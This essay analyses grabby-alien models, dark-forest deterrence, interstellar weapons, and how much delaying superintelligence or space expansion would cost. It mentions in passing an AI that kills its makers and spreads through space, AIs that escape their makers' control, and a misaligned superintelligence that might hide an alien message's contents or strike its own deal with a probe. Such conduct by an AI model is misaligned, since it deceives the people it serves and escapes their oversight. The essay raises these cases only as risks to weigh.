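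Even that result depends on fitting each parameter closely. Models that allow for wide uncertainty in all the parameters give opposite answers under the two rules. Self-indication makes it almost certain that there will be grabby civilisations somewhere we could reach or send a signal to. Self-sampling among civilisations at our stage gives a probability of about 85 per cent that there will be none. Under self-sampling, a simpler explanation for our early date is that planets around long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable. If astronomers found that those planets could support advanced life, self-sampling would favour grabby civilisations. Telescope observations of planets around these small, dim stars could therefore provide evidence about whether humanity will have rivals.

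Self-indication also has the uncomfortable consequence of favouring slow expansion. Olson and Ord show that it divides the prior probability of each expansion speed *v* by *v*³, because slower expanders leave more room for civilisations like ours. Someone who starts out evenly split between top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of light speed should become 99.9 per cent confident in the lower one. A perfect survey that found no expanders would cancel this shift.

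The rule also divides the probability of each value of *q* by *q*, where *q* is the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. Someone evenly split between 10 per cent and 1 per cent should therefore move to about 91 per cent confidence in the lower figure. Only humanity's own successful expansion, rather than any survey of the sky, would reverse this shift, and by then the warning would be of no use.

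Olson and Ord infer that every independent danger all civilisations face on the way to expansion is probably worse than we thought, whereas Sandberg and colleagues found little cause for alarm in the lack of evidence of other civilisations. They disagree because only Olson and Ord use the anthropic rule of self-indication. Olson and Ord's added pessimism applies to outcomes in which nothing from Earth expands, such as a war that destroyed both people and machines. It does not apply to an AI that killed its makers and then spread through space, because their model counts that as a successful expansion.

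The prediction about speed offers a partial test. If engineers find that spacecraft can travel between galaxies at nearly the speed of light, either the self-indication assumption or the picture of expanding civilisations is probably wrong, and the extra pessimism about *q* loses its support.

### Neighbours who might be close but hidden

The distances above apply to civilisations that spread visibly, and others could be much nearer. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, prefers the most mundane explanation of the silence, that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations and none of them rebuilds stars, settles much of the galaxy or runs powerful beacons for long. If so, contact with one could come fairly soon by historical standards. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that civilisations cannot keep growing exponentially, so the absence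 of a galactic empire does not show that there are no other civilisations.

On the "zoo hypothesis", aliens know about us and deliberately leave us alone. Others might hide because they are afraid.

All these explanations work only if nearly every civilisation behaves alike for billions of years, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. Kipping notes that a zoo would require a common culture across the whole galaxy, where messages take up to 100,000 years to arrive. The objection is weaker if one early civilisation sent copies of one AI to every star, since the copies could follow the same policy without consulting each other.

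Expansion might also be quiet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* takes the apparent absence of small probes in or near the solar system as evidence that no old civilisation with self-sustaining industry was ever close enough to send them. Such probes would be easy to miss, so this is much weaker evidence than the lack of any sign that the galaxy has been rebuilt.

### What could happen within centuries

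The possible encounters have very different dates.

| Encounter | When it could happen | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a signal from within the galaxy | Any day | Quiet civilisations are common and almost none expand |
| Finding a probe in the solar system | Any day | Somebody sent one and nobody has noticed it |
| Human settlers reaching an inhabited system 650 light-years away | About 6,500 years after departure, at a tenth of light speed | A close neighbour that has stayed quiet |
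| Meeting a grabby civilisation | Probably in 200 million to 2 billion years | The grabby model is roughly right |

An AI could start reasoning about distant minds as soon as somebody built it, so the kind of encounter Bostrom describes does not depend on any of these dates.

Grabby civilisations give almost no reason to rush the development of superintelligence. In the comparison between a rushed and a careful superintelligence, rushing was safer only if the chance of attack during the delay exceeded 1.4 per cent, even when extra care cut the risk from AI by just one percentage point. The faster of the two simulated cases gives a 1 per cent chance of a meeting within six million years. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, the chance of a meeting during a 500-year delay is slightly less than one in a million, more than 10,000 times too small to make rushing safer.

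A quiet civilisation in our own galaxy could arrive sooner, but it has had millions or billions of years to do so. For its ships to turn up in the few centuries when humanity was deciding about AI would be a remarkable coincidence. If a probe were already here and watching, its timing would not be a coincidence if it responded to something people did. Nobody has evidence of such a probe, but if one existed and was waiting for advanced AI, building the AI sooner would only bring the encounter forward.

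## What an encounter would be like, and whether AI would help

Any civilisation humanity meets will probably have had advanced technology for much longer. People have used radio for little more than a century, and a civilisation that can cross interstellar space can already do something people cannot. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, infer that almost any contact would go the way the aliens wanted. How much superintelligence would help therefore depends on what the aliens want and how far it would let people resist them.

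### Machines or their makers

Naudé expects any aliens we meet to be machines, because he thinks that AI will take over from people on Earth and that Earth is typical. In the forecast he relies on, a superintelligence becomes the single highest power on its planet within about forty years.

This argument assumes that an untested forecast about one planet holds for many. Some species might never build superintelligence and still send crewed ships. The argument also applies mainly to travellers, whereas a radio signal could come from living beings who have never left their home planet.

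People could not predict much about the visitors' behavior just from knowing they were machines. An AI that served its makers faithfully would act on their values, while one that had escaped their control might pursue almost any goal. The aliens might also disagree among themselves, and Baum and colleagues suggest that several factions from one planet could contact Earth for different reasons.

### The dark forest

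In Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, civilisations are like armed hunters creeping through a wood. A hunter who finds another cannot tell whether the other is dangerous, so he shoots. The dark forest hypothesis, a proposed answer to the Fermi question, is that civilisations exist but hide because those that reveal themselves get destroyed.

The argument's premises are that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions and that limited resources give everyone a possible motive to attack. Messages take years or centuries to arrive, and *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) also questions whether people could translate an alien message at all. Two civilisations that cannot communicate might each attack for fear that the other will, which philosophers call a Hobbesian trap.

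The other premise is that technology can advance suddenly, so a civilisation that looks harmless may be dangerous by the time anyone can reach it. Superintelligence would be such an advance, so on this view a civilisation about to build it would be an especially tempting target.

Naudé uses two games to show what these premises imply. Let *L* be the loss to a civilisation that is destroyed, and *G* the gain to another from removing a possible future attacker. In the first game, Earth decides whether to broadcast its existence, without knowing that aliens live at Proxima Centauri. In the second, the aliens have already found Earth and move first.

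| Game | What happens | Earth's payoff | The aliens' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Earth stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcast | Earth broadcasts, and the aliens reply or stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcast | Earth broadcasts, and the aliens strike | −*L* | *G* |
| Discovery | The aliens strike | −*L* | *G* |
| Discovery | The aliens wait, and Earth strikes | *G* | −*L* |
| Discovery | The aliens wait, and Earth does nothing | 0 | 0 |

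In the broadcast game, the aliens gain only by striking, so Earth does best to stay silent. In the discovery game, Earth would gain by striking if the aliens waited, so the aliens, foreseeing this, strike first.

### Changing the assumptions

Both games produce war because they assume that attackers lose nothing by striking, always succeed and face no retaliation from anyone, while friendly contact is worth nothing. In the broadcast game, *G* is the value of preventing a later attack, but Earth never attacks, so the aliens are rewarded for preventing something that cannot happen. Naudé remarks that a civilisation might hesitate to strike for fear of revealing its position, but neither game includes this fear.

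Suppose first that striking lowers the payoff of whichever side does it by *c*. If *c* is greater than *G*, Earth would no longer strike in the discovery game. The aliens would then get nothing by waiting and lose by striking, so both sides would hold back. How large *c* must be depends on what each side expects. If *G* is only the value of safety, it is close to zero when neither side fears an attack, so even a small *c* prevents a strike. When both sides expect an attack, *G* is large and the same *c* may not be enough.

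Retaliation is a stronger reason for restraint. A civilisation that cares only about survival should strike only if the chance that striking leads to its own destruction is lower than the chance that the other side will destroy it if it waits.

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues that an attacker could hardly ever make the risk of a counterattack small. It would have to identify every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and escape punishment by anyone else. If these have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, the chance of a counterattack is

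1 − *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

An attacker that was 95 per cent sure of each would still face an 18.5 per cent chance of a counterattack. At 90 per cent, the chance would be 34 per cent. To cut that to 1 per cent, the attacker would need to be about 99.75 per cent sure of each.

Distance makes such confidence hard to justify. Even if the Milky Way held a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. The attackers would see their target as it was 200 years earlier, and their weapons would take at least another 200 years to arrive. By then the victim might have colonies, weapons and a superintelligence of its own. A few survivors could also recover. At 1 per cent growth a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says little more than 700, which would take growth of 2 per cent.)

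Korhonen compares the aliens' position with that of the United States early in the Cold War. In 1954, American military planners briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. The United States never did so, partly because it feared retaliation. Korhonen estimates from more recent nuclear planning that the prospect of losing 1 to 10 per cent of everything may be enough to deter an attacker.

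The formula probably overstates the danger to the attacker, because it counts every failure as a counterattack, but survivors might be unable to strike back or might prefer to hide. It also leaves out the risk of not attacking. Aliens who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would eventually destroy them might accept an 18.5 per cent risk to prevent it. Korhonen gives good reasons to expect interstellar wars to be rare, but those reasons apply less to a frightened civilisation that expects to have the same neighbour for millions of years.

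Finally, contact might bring benefits. Suppose that a strike is free, always succeeds and brings no retaliation, as in Naudé's games, but that peaceful trade would be worth a tenth as much as survival. A civilisation that gained only safety from a strike would then do better to wait if *q* was below about 9 per cent. Korhonen appeals to the principle of comparative advantage, under which even very unequal partners can gain from trade. But the principle assumes that the weaker partner gets to keep what it owns. A superintelligence that could simply take the solar system might have no reason to trade with us.

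### Witnesses nobody has seen

An attacker also has to worry about civilisations it has not found. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) found that ten of sixteen earlier treatments of the decision to strike assume a fixed set of players.

Dam's main example is a civilisation whose neighbour is certain to attack it. In each period, the civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if nobody attacks. Its own strike would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying the neighbour, and the neighbour's attack would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. Over three periods, the civilisation would be alive at the start of 2.63 periods on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

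Striking a hostile neighbour is clearly better than holding back if no other civilisation is involved. But an unseen civilisation might punish the strike, destroy the neighbour even without one, or help a civilisation that had held back. If the attacker can assume nothing about what unseen civilisations would do, the case for striking holds only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5 per cent. This limit falls to 39.8 per cent over seven periods and 3.9 per cent over 201.

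Above the limit, striking might still be right, but knowing everything about the neighbour is no longer enough to show that it is, because some beliefs about the outsiders would favour another choice. Arguments for restraint are limited in a similar way. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the attacker to a weak enemy. The weak enemy then attacks first, which leads a much stronger enemy to use its single attack elsewhere. On average, the striker is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

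Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, are more optimistic. They argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen, and that something may be keeping them all from attacking. They could fear witnesses, or most of them could be hiding.

The presence of other civilisations could even protect a weaker one. In Liu's novels, humans hold off a stronger invader by threatening to broadcast the position of its home star, so that another civilisation will destroy it. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses deterrence in the novels as a formal game. The threat requires a powerful transmitter but not superintelligence. It works only if the invader believes that a third party is listening and would attack.

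### Attack and defence between stars

In the games, Naudé also assumes that whoever strikes first wins. Stone originally expected attackers to have the advantage at the limits of technology, with vacuum decay as the main example. But a bubble of vacuum decay would normally destroy whoever set it off before it reached anyone else, so it is useless to a civilisation that strikes first to survive.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge analyses more conventional weapons in an essay that Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains. Millidge imagines two civilisations in neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, both at the limits of technology and each using the energy of an entire galaxy.

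Lasers would give no warning, because the first light to arrive would be the attack itself. A galaxy's worth of lasers might deliver 10^35 watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But the attackers would see the target where it was 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. So they could hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but not habitats that changed course at random.

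Missiles could correct their aim on the way, but unless they travelled at almost the speed of light, the defenders would see the light from their launch many thousands of years before they arrived. The defenders could then use lasers to nudge the missiles off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.

Invasion ships have the worst prospects because they need to slow down. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that they must carry fuel for braking, which makes them much harder to accelerate. Their exhaust would also be visible for thousands of years as they braked.

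Millidge concludes that a civilisation that had prepared and spread out would be almost impossible to destroy. War would rarely be worthwhile even for an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, because it could make more of them by staying in its own galaxy than by invading another.

The lasers may be even less useful than this suggests. An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, argues that Millidge greatly underestimates how much a beam spreads, though it accepts that the overall conclusion may still hold. An infrared beam from a mirror one kilometre wide would be about 24 billion kilometres across after 2.5 million light-years. Keeping it as narrow as the Earth over that distance would take a mirror, or a group of mirrors working as one, almost two million kilometres wide, which is wider than the Sun. A civilisation that controlled a galaxy might still be able to build that.

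Faster missiles are a more serious problem for the defender. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a craft travelling so close to the speed of light that the signals it gave off a year before impact would arrive only 0.15 seconds ahead of it. The paper argues that such threats give civilisations a strong motive to hide or to strike first. But the craft could not easily change course. If it could accelerate at about 1 g, it could move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in its final year. An attacker must therefore choose between surprise and the ability to follow a moving target.

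Moving targets would be hard to hit even at much shorter range. An attacker firing a laser at a free-floating habitat 100 light-years away would have to aim using light that left the habitat 100 years earlier, and the beam would take another 100 years to reach it. If the habitat changed its speed by one kilometre a second at the start of those 200 years, it would be about six billion kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

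Humanity has none of these advantages. It lives on one planet, whose orbit an enemy could predict far into the future. A superintelligence whose computers were all on Earth would be just as easy to hit as the people, and a light-speed attack would give it no time to react. A superintelligence would help mainly by building scattered habitats, sensors and weapons before an attack. Wiblin thinks humanity could have backups in random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years, and that an attack in that time is very unlikely because nobody has attacked in the past billion years.

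### How expansion might provoke an attack

Aliens who wanted nothing from humanity might still attack it because it was spreading. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish aliens, who value only their own interests, from universalist ones, who value the same things wherever they occur. Even universalists might attack if they valued the number or variety of civilisations and concluded that a rapidly growing humanity would destroy others. They would have reason to act early, because a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it spreads.

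For that reason, Baum and colleagues recommend that humanity avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation. They see this as a minor argument for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, since distant astronomers could observe the changes that emissions cause in Earth's atmosphere.

Korhonen worries more about starships than about growth. A one-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as 107 million tonnes of TNT, about twice that of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. At three-quarters of the speed of light, it carries more energy than all the world's nuclear weapons combined, by Korhonen's estimate. A telescope like Hubble might spot a large probe aimed at Earth only 12 to 24 hours before impact. Anyone watching a human probe approach their planet would also struggle to tell whether it was an explorer or a weapon. Korhonen therefore wants mission planners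 to make sure that nobody lives at the destination, which would be very difficult if a civilisation there were hiding.

By contrast, Korhonen thinks deliberate radio messages are fairly safe, because hostile aliens would have to consider that a message from an apparently weak civilisation might be bait, sent by a stronger one to identify attackers. This seems less reassuring if the aliens can study Earth's atmosphere and see how recently its industry began.

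The danger from expansion depends on how quickly it happens. If people begin a conspicuous expansion in 2100 and a civilisation 200 light-years away objects, it cannot see the expansion before 2300 or hit Earth before 2500. Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could be up to 40 light-years from Earth by then. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, machines use up Mercury in 31 years, before anyone more than 31 light-years away could know they had started. But a slow expansion could leave humanity conspicuous and still concentrated around one star for centuries.

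If advanced AI made expansion faster, it would shorten the most dangerous period, but it would also make humanity look more like the kind of civilisation universalists fear. A nearby observer, or one that had already left weapons in the solar system, could respond long before the settlers were far enough away to be safe.

### Accidents and hostile messages

Some encounters could be disastrous even if nobody intended harm. Baum and colleagues list diseases, invasive species, self-replicating probes with faulty designs and misaligned AI that had escaped from well-meaning aliens. Staying quiet would not stop something that spread everywhere regardless of who was there. Baum and colleagues also describe good outcomes, such as learning new mathematics or getting advice on how to avoid technological disasters. They give no probabilities, and they warn that listing more harmful scenarios than beneficial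 ones does not make harm more likely.

Such advice would have to come by message or visit, and an attack might come either way. A message could arrive long before an invasion fleet, because it travels at the speed of light and never has to slow down. It can also reach many civilisations at once.

A message could cause harm that its senders never intended, as well as deliberate harm like the "killer code" that Naudé fears. Baum and colleagues imagine friendly aliens describing their own biology to help people avoid catching their diseases, and someone on Earth then using the information to make a weapon. They advise people to be equally careful about what they send and to limit early messages to simple mathematics, because a hostile listener could use details of human biology to design a disease.

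If Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are right that people might be unable to translate an alien message, peaceful intentions would be hard to communicate, but so would dangerous instructions. Advanced AI might remove that protection by translating messages that people could not. It could also run or build what it decoded much faster than people could check it. People could examine a suspicious message on isolated computers, with no AI able to act on its contents.

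### What would help in each case

A civilisation could prepare by building superintelligence, spreading over many systems or staying quiet. Their value differs from one encounter to another.

| Encounter | What would help most | Why the alternatives would help less |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens detected at a distance, with no message | Staying quiet while people work out who they are | There is nothing yet to fight or escape |
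| A hostile message | Superintelligence that can examine it safely; until then, refusing to act on it | Silence does not stop a broadcast, and settlements can pass the message on |
| An alien probe already in the solar system | Superintelligence, to understand the probe and respond | It is too late to hide, and distant settlements could not save Earth |
| A strike from another star | Spreading over many systems and moving unpredictably | Silence works only if nobody has noticed Earth, and a superintelligence on Earth could be destroyed with it |
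| A cautious civilisation that fears expansion | Staying quiet until humanity can spread quickly | Visible progress in AI or spaceflight may provoke it |
| A superintelligent civilisation expanding towards us | Superintelligence and many settlements together | Silence does not stop someone who wants every star |
| Distant minds that people only reason about | Superintelligence that is inclined to cooperate | Neither settlement nor silence affects their reasoning |

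In every row where superintelligence helps, it helps only if it is aligned. A misaligned one might hide a message's contents or make its own deal with a probe.

Humanity would probably need both superintelligence and settlements beyond the solar system to defend itself against an expanding civilisation. Settlements without superintelligence might survive an attack on Earth, but they would probably lose a long contest with an enemy that could outthink them. A superintelligence that never left the solar system would have the energy of only one star, while its enemy might have the energy of millions.

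## What delay costs, with and without rivals

Humanity may eventually need both superintelligence and settlements around other stars, but developing them carefully takes time. While people wait, stars burn their fuel unused, and the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. Another civilisation might also claim places that people could have settled. Whether these losses justify hurrying depends on how large they are compared with what would remain, and on whether one counts everyone who could live in the future or only people alive now.

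### Galaxies that slip out of reach

The expansion of space is accelerating. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. The region within that distance, the reachable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year each year, and roughly three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable.

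Three galaxies are only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable total. Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is what matters, though he accepts that losing whole galaxies seems to call for haste. It would take 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the total. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together with our own, would remain within reach. The proportions lost are much the same for slower ships, although a ship limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

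Starlight that goes unused during a delay adds little to the total loss. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so if settlers could use only its light, each year of delay would waste one ten-billionth of it. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If settlers could use a method like that, the starlight they missed would be a tiny share of the energy available to them.

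Ord assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Measurements fit this to within about 10 per cent. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion might eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation would have much less time. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit to how many galaxies people could reach, and they would lose less by waiting.

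### Counting the loss in lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, measures the loss from delay in lives never lived. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes perhaps 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support 10^38 simulated people at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay would prevent 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second. With ten billion biological people around each star instead, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

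Even though delay loses welfare, Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants as much total welfare as possible should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Raising the chance of ever settling the stars by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, many writers now use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failing to expand at all, which can make the loss from delay sound much larger than it is.

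The count of lives also assumes that the lives missed during a century without settlers are permanently lost. If settlers could store matter and use it later, most of those lives would only be postponed. Ord points out that computing needs less energy in a colder universe, so the best time to run simulated minds might be over a trillion years away. People would still have to reach the galaxies before cosmic expansion put those galaxies out of range.

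Starting earlier may not give humanity more time. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, shows that the benefit of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If an outside event will end our history on a fixed date, starting earlier leaves more years before that date. If people will destroy themselves a set time after reaching a particular technology, reaching it sooner only makes the same history happen earlier.

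### The break-even rule

Let *P* be the chance that humanity survives the development of AI and settles the stars if it goes as fast as it can. Suppose a delay raises that chance to *P′* but loses a fraction *f* of the resources. If the value of success is proportional to the resources people reach, hurrying is worth *P* on average and waiting is worth *P′*(1 − *f*). Waiting is better if

*P′*(1 − *f*) > *P*

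Ord's figure gives an *f* of about one in 50 million for a century's delay. The table shows how much a delay would have to raise the chance of success if that chance were 80 per cent without it.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Chance of success needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 80.0000016% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 80.00016% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 80.016% |
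| 100 million years | 2% | 81.6% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 100% |

Even a long reflection lasting tens of thousands of years would lose only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies. Slightly improving what people did with the rest would make up for that loss, because Ord treats a gain in quality the same way as a gain in safety. Faster ships could also make up for delay. Raising their top speed from 80 to 81 per cent of the speed of light would increase the volume they could reach by 3.8 per cent, enough to offset a delay of about 180 million years.

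However, *P′* must include everything that could go wrong during the wait. Ord's estimate of natural existential risk, one in 10,000 per century, is already 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost in that time, and dangers such as engineered diseases could add much more. People who accept the rule should therefore worry far more about what might kill them during the wait than about the lost galaxies.

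*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI development over much shorter periods. In its model, a month's pause is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from later development by more than the danger people face by waiting that month. The simplest version assumes that the laboratory then continues exactly as it would have without the pause. That assumption fails when computing power is growing, because a laboratory that has waited can move faster when it resumes.

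### When others want the same galaxies

Suppose humanity and another civilisation are *D* light-years apart and both expand at speed *v*. If they start together, they meet halfway. If humanity starts *t* years late, the other civilisation has already covered a distance *vt*, and the two split the remaining distance equally. The border is then (*D* − *vt*)/2 from Earth, which is *vt*/2 closer than if both had started together.

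With rivals on every side, humanity's territory is roughly a sphere of radius *D*/2. A late start removes a thin shell from it, and for short delays the share of the volume lost is about

3*vt*/*D*

This comes to 3 parts in 10 million if rivals are a billion light-years away, expansion is at nearly the speed of light and the delay is a century. That is about 15 times the loss from cosmic expansion, but a rise in the chance of success from 80 to 80.000024 per cent would still justify the delay. The next table gives the loss for other distances, using the exact formula, 1 − (1 − *vt*/*D*)³.

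| Distance to rivals on every side | Territory lost by waiting 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion light-years | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 100 million light-years | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 1 million light-years | 0.03% | 3% | Everything |
| 1,000 light-years | 27% | Everything | Everything |

In the grabby aliens model, neighbours are roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart, so its estimates belong near the top of the table. A nearby rival that started expanding at the same time as humanity would change the answer completely, but this would be a remarkable coincidence.

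Among other things, the calculation leaves out the possibility that rivals have already set out. If they have a head start of *h* years, the share lost becomes 3*vt*/(*D* − *vh*). This is ten times as large as with no head start if they have already crossed nine-tenths of the distance.

The two sides may also travel at different speeds. Along the line between their homes, the share of its reach that humanity loses by waiting depends on the rivals' speed but not on humanity's. Waiting might, however, make humanity's ships faster. If both sides would otherwise travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light, raising humanity's speed to 91 per cent would make up for about 6 million years of delay against rivals a billion light-years away.

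Because the universe is expanding, two civilisations setting out now from places more than 33 billion light-years apart could never reach the same galaxy, so rivals that distant can be ignored. Conflict could matter more than this limit, because the formula assumes that each side keeps whatever it reaches first. If a stronger civilisation can take territory from a weaker one, arriving early with worse technology may be no advantage.

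If neighbours would make good use of the stars that humanity left to them, the losses from a late start and from human extinction would shrink by the same factor, so the break-even rule would stay the same. But if failure meant a misaligned AI that took those stars too, only the loss from a late start would shrink, and there would be more reason to wait.

### Racing someone from Earth

The border formula doesn't apply to a rival on Earth, because the distance between the rivals is zero. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers two groups with fully developed technology that set out from the same place at the same time. The group with more resources wins everywhere, because it can send probes of the same weight to the same destinations and use its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but if the richer one finds out, it can do the same.

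The incentive trap that Kennedy described applies here too. For a destination *L* light-years away, a wait of *d* years to raise the speed from *v*₁ to *v*₂, measured as fractions of the speed of light, pays off if

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*

Travelling at 81 rather than 80 per cent of light speed shortens a journey of 100 light-years by about 18 months, and one of a billion light-years by about 15 million years. Waiting for this improvement brings an earlier arrival only if the wait is shorter than the time saved. An early start therefore matters much more in a race for the nearest stars than in a race for distant galaxies.

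Sandberg suggests that sensible rivals might all wait until their technology could hardly improve further. Waiting would suit the richer group and give the poorer one a reason to launch early and in secret. The decisive competition might therefore be in the solar system, over industry and the AI to run it, long before anyone left for another galaxy. A country that feared losing this competition would have a strong reason to rush its AI development, even though intergalactic expansion could wait.

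The poorer group can instead settle nearby systems first and use their energy for a faster launch. In Sandberg's example, one group starts with 80 per cent of the solar system's resources and reaches a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years. The other would need 361 years to go directly, but it can arrive in 214 if it gathers resources on the way, provided it spends more than 7 years but less than 40 gathering them.

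The example assumes that settlers can use new resources as soon as they arrive. Sandberg and Armstrong had earlier estimated a delay of about 40 years, long enough to lose the race. The strategy works better over longer distances, but the richer group could copy it.

Sandberg also assumes that nobody can profit from stealing territory, because a defender could destroy the resources there rather than surrender them. In this model, the main question when competing with aliens is where to send probes. Nearby space contains few resources, and others will probably have claimed the most distant places by the time probes arrive. The best targets are at about the typical distance between civilisations. There is no race if that distance is too great for anyone to cross before the universe's expansion separates the civilisations.

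For one country, losing to another could be a total loss, in which case no gain in safety would justify waiting alone. For humanity, the resources would still go to people whichever country won, and the loss would depend on how differently the two countries would use them. An agreement to wait together could therefore benefit both countries even if neither would wait alone.

### The people who would not live to see it

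About 170,000 people die every day. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive now should want to wait for superintelligence, which might cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if it kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that building it immediately kills everyone, doing so gives people more years on average than never building it when

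(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. People could also wait for researchers to make the AI safer, and Bostrom calculates how long they should wait. These are some of his results, from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the remaining AI risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
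| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls neither very slowly nor very quickly. The best wait also depends on how people value the future. If they count each year as worth 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait in the 1 per cent row with a starting risk of 50 per cent rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait returns to zero.

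In more detailed versions of the model, it is better to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to test.

The short waits depend partly on a simplification. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, starting now. But the actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people will die much later. A more realistic death rate does not change the 97 per cent threshold, but it lengthens the best wait from eight months to nine or ten years when the starting risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

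In the same example, how long to wait depends heavily on whose welfare counts. People should wait as long as the yearly fall in AI risk is larger than the yearly loss from waiting.

| What counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Total future welfare, with no other dangers | 1 part in 5 billion | About 175 years |
| The same, with rivals a billion light-years away on every side | About 3 parts in a billion | About 150 years |
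| Total future welfare, with natural risks at Ord's estimate | 1 part in a million | About 95 years |
| Total future welfare, with a 0.1% yearly risk from everything except AI | 1 part in 1,000 | About 29 years |
| People alive now, at a realistic death rate | 0.75% at first, rising as they age | 9 to 10 years |
| People alive now, at Bostrom's constant death rate | 2.5% | 8 months |

The longest waits depend on the doubtful assumption that alignment research keeps progressing at the same rate for over a century. But how long to wait depends heavily on other existential risks and barely on distant rivals.

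Some people fit neither group. Someone who gives future welfare 1 per cent less weight each year would think a century's delay loses 63 per cent of the value of expansion, but would care very little about galaxies that take millions of years to reach. Someone who thinks one galaxy is enough for humanity would hardly mind losing the others.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice to count only people alive now, because many of them care about future generations. He doubts that most people would accept even a small chance of everyone dying in return for a thousand years of life. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom's paper does not discuss.

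In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in his 97 per cent threshold to stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, it would be acceptable to kill 96 per cent of people for certain if the rest then lived for 1,400 years, but few people would agree to that. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that he left the interests of possible future generations for later work.

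His argument also gives much less reason to hurry interstellar expansion than to hurry superintelligence. The cures would come from AI on Earth, and the solar system has far more energy and material than people now use. In 2003, Bostrom suggested that living people might gain enormously from distant resources if they could use them to gain greater mental powers and much longer lives. Even then, most could wait a century. At a death rate that gives an average lifespan of 1,400 years, about 93 per cent of them would survive that delay, though almost none would survive 10,000 years of reflection.

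### Delays that never end

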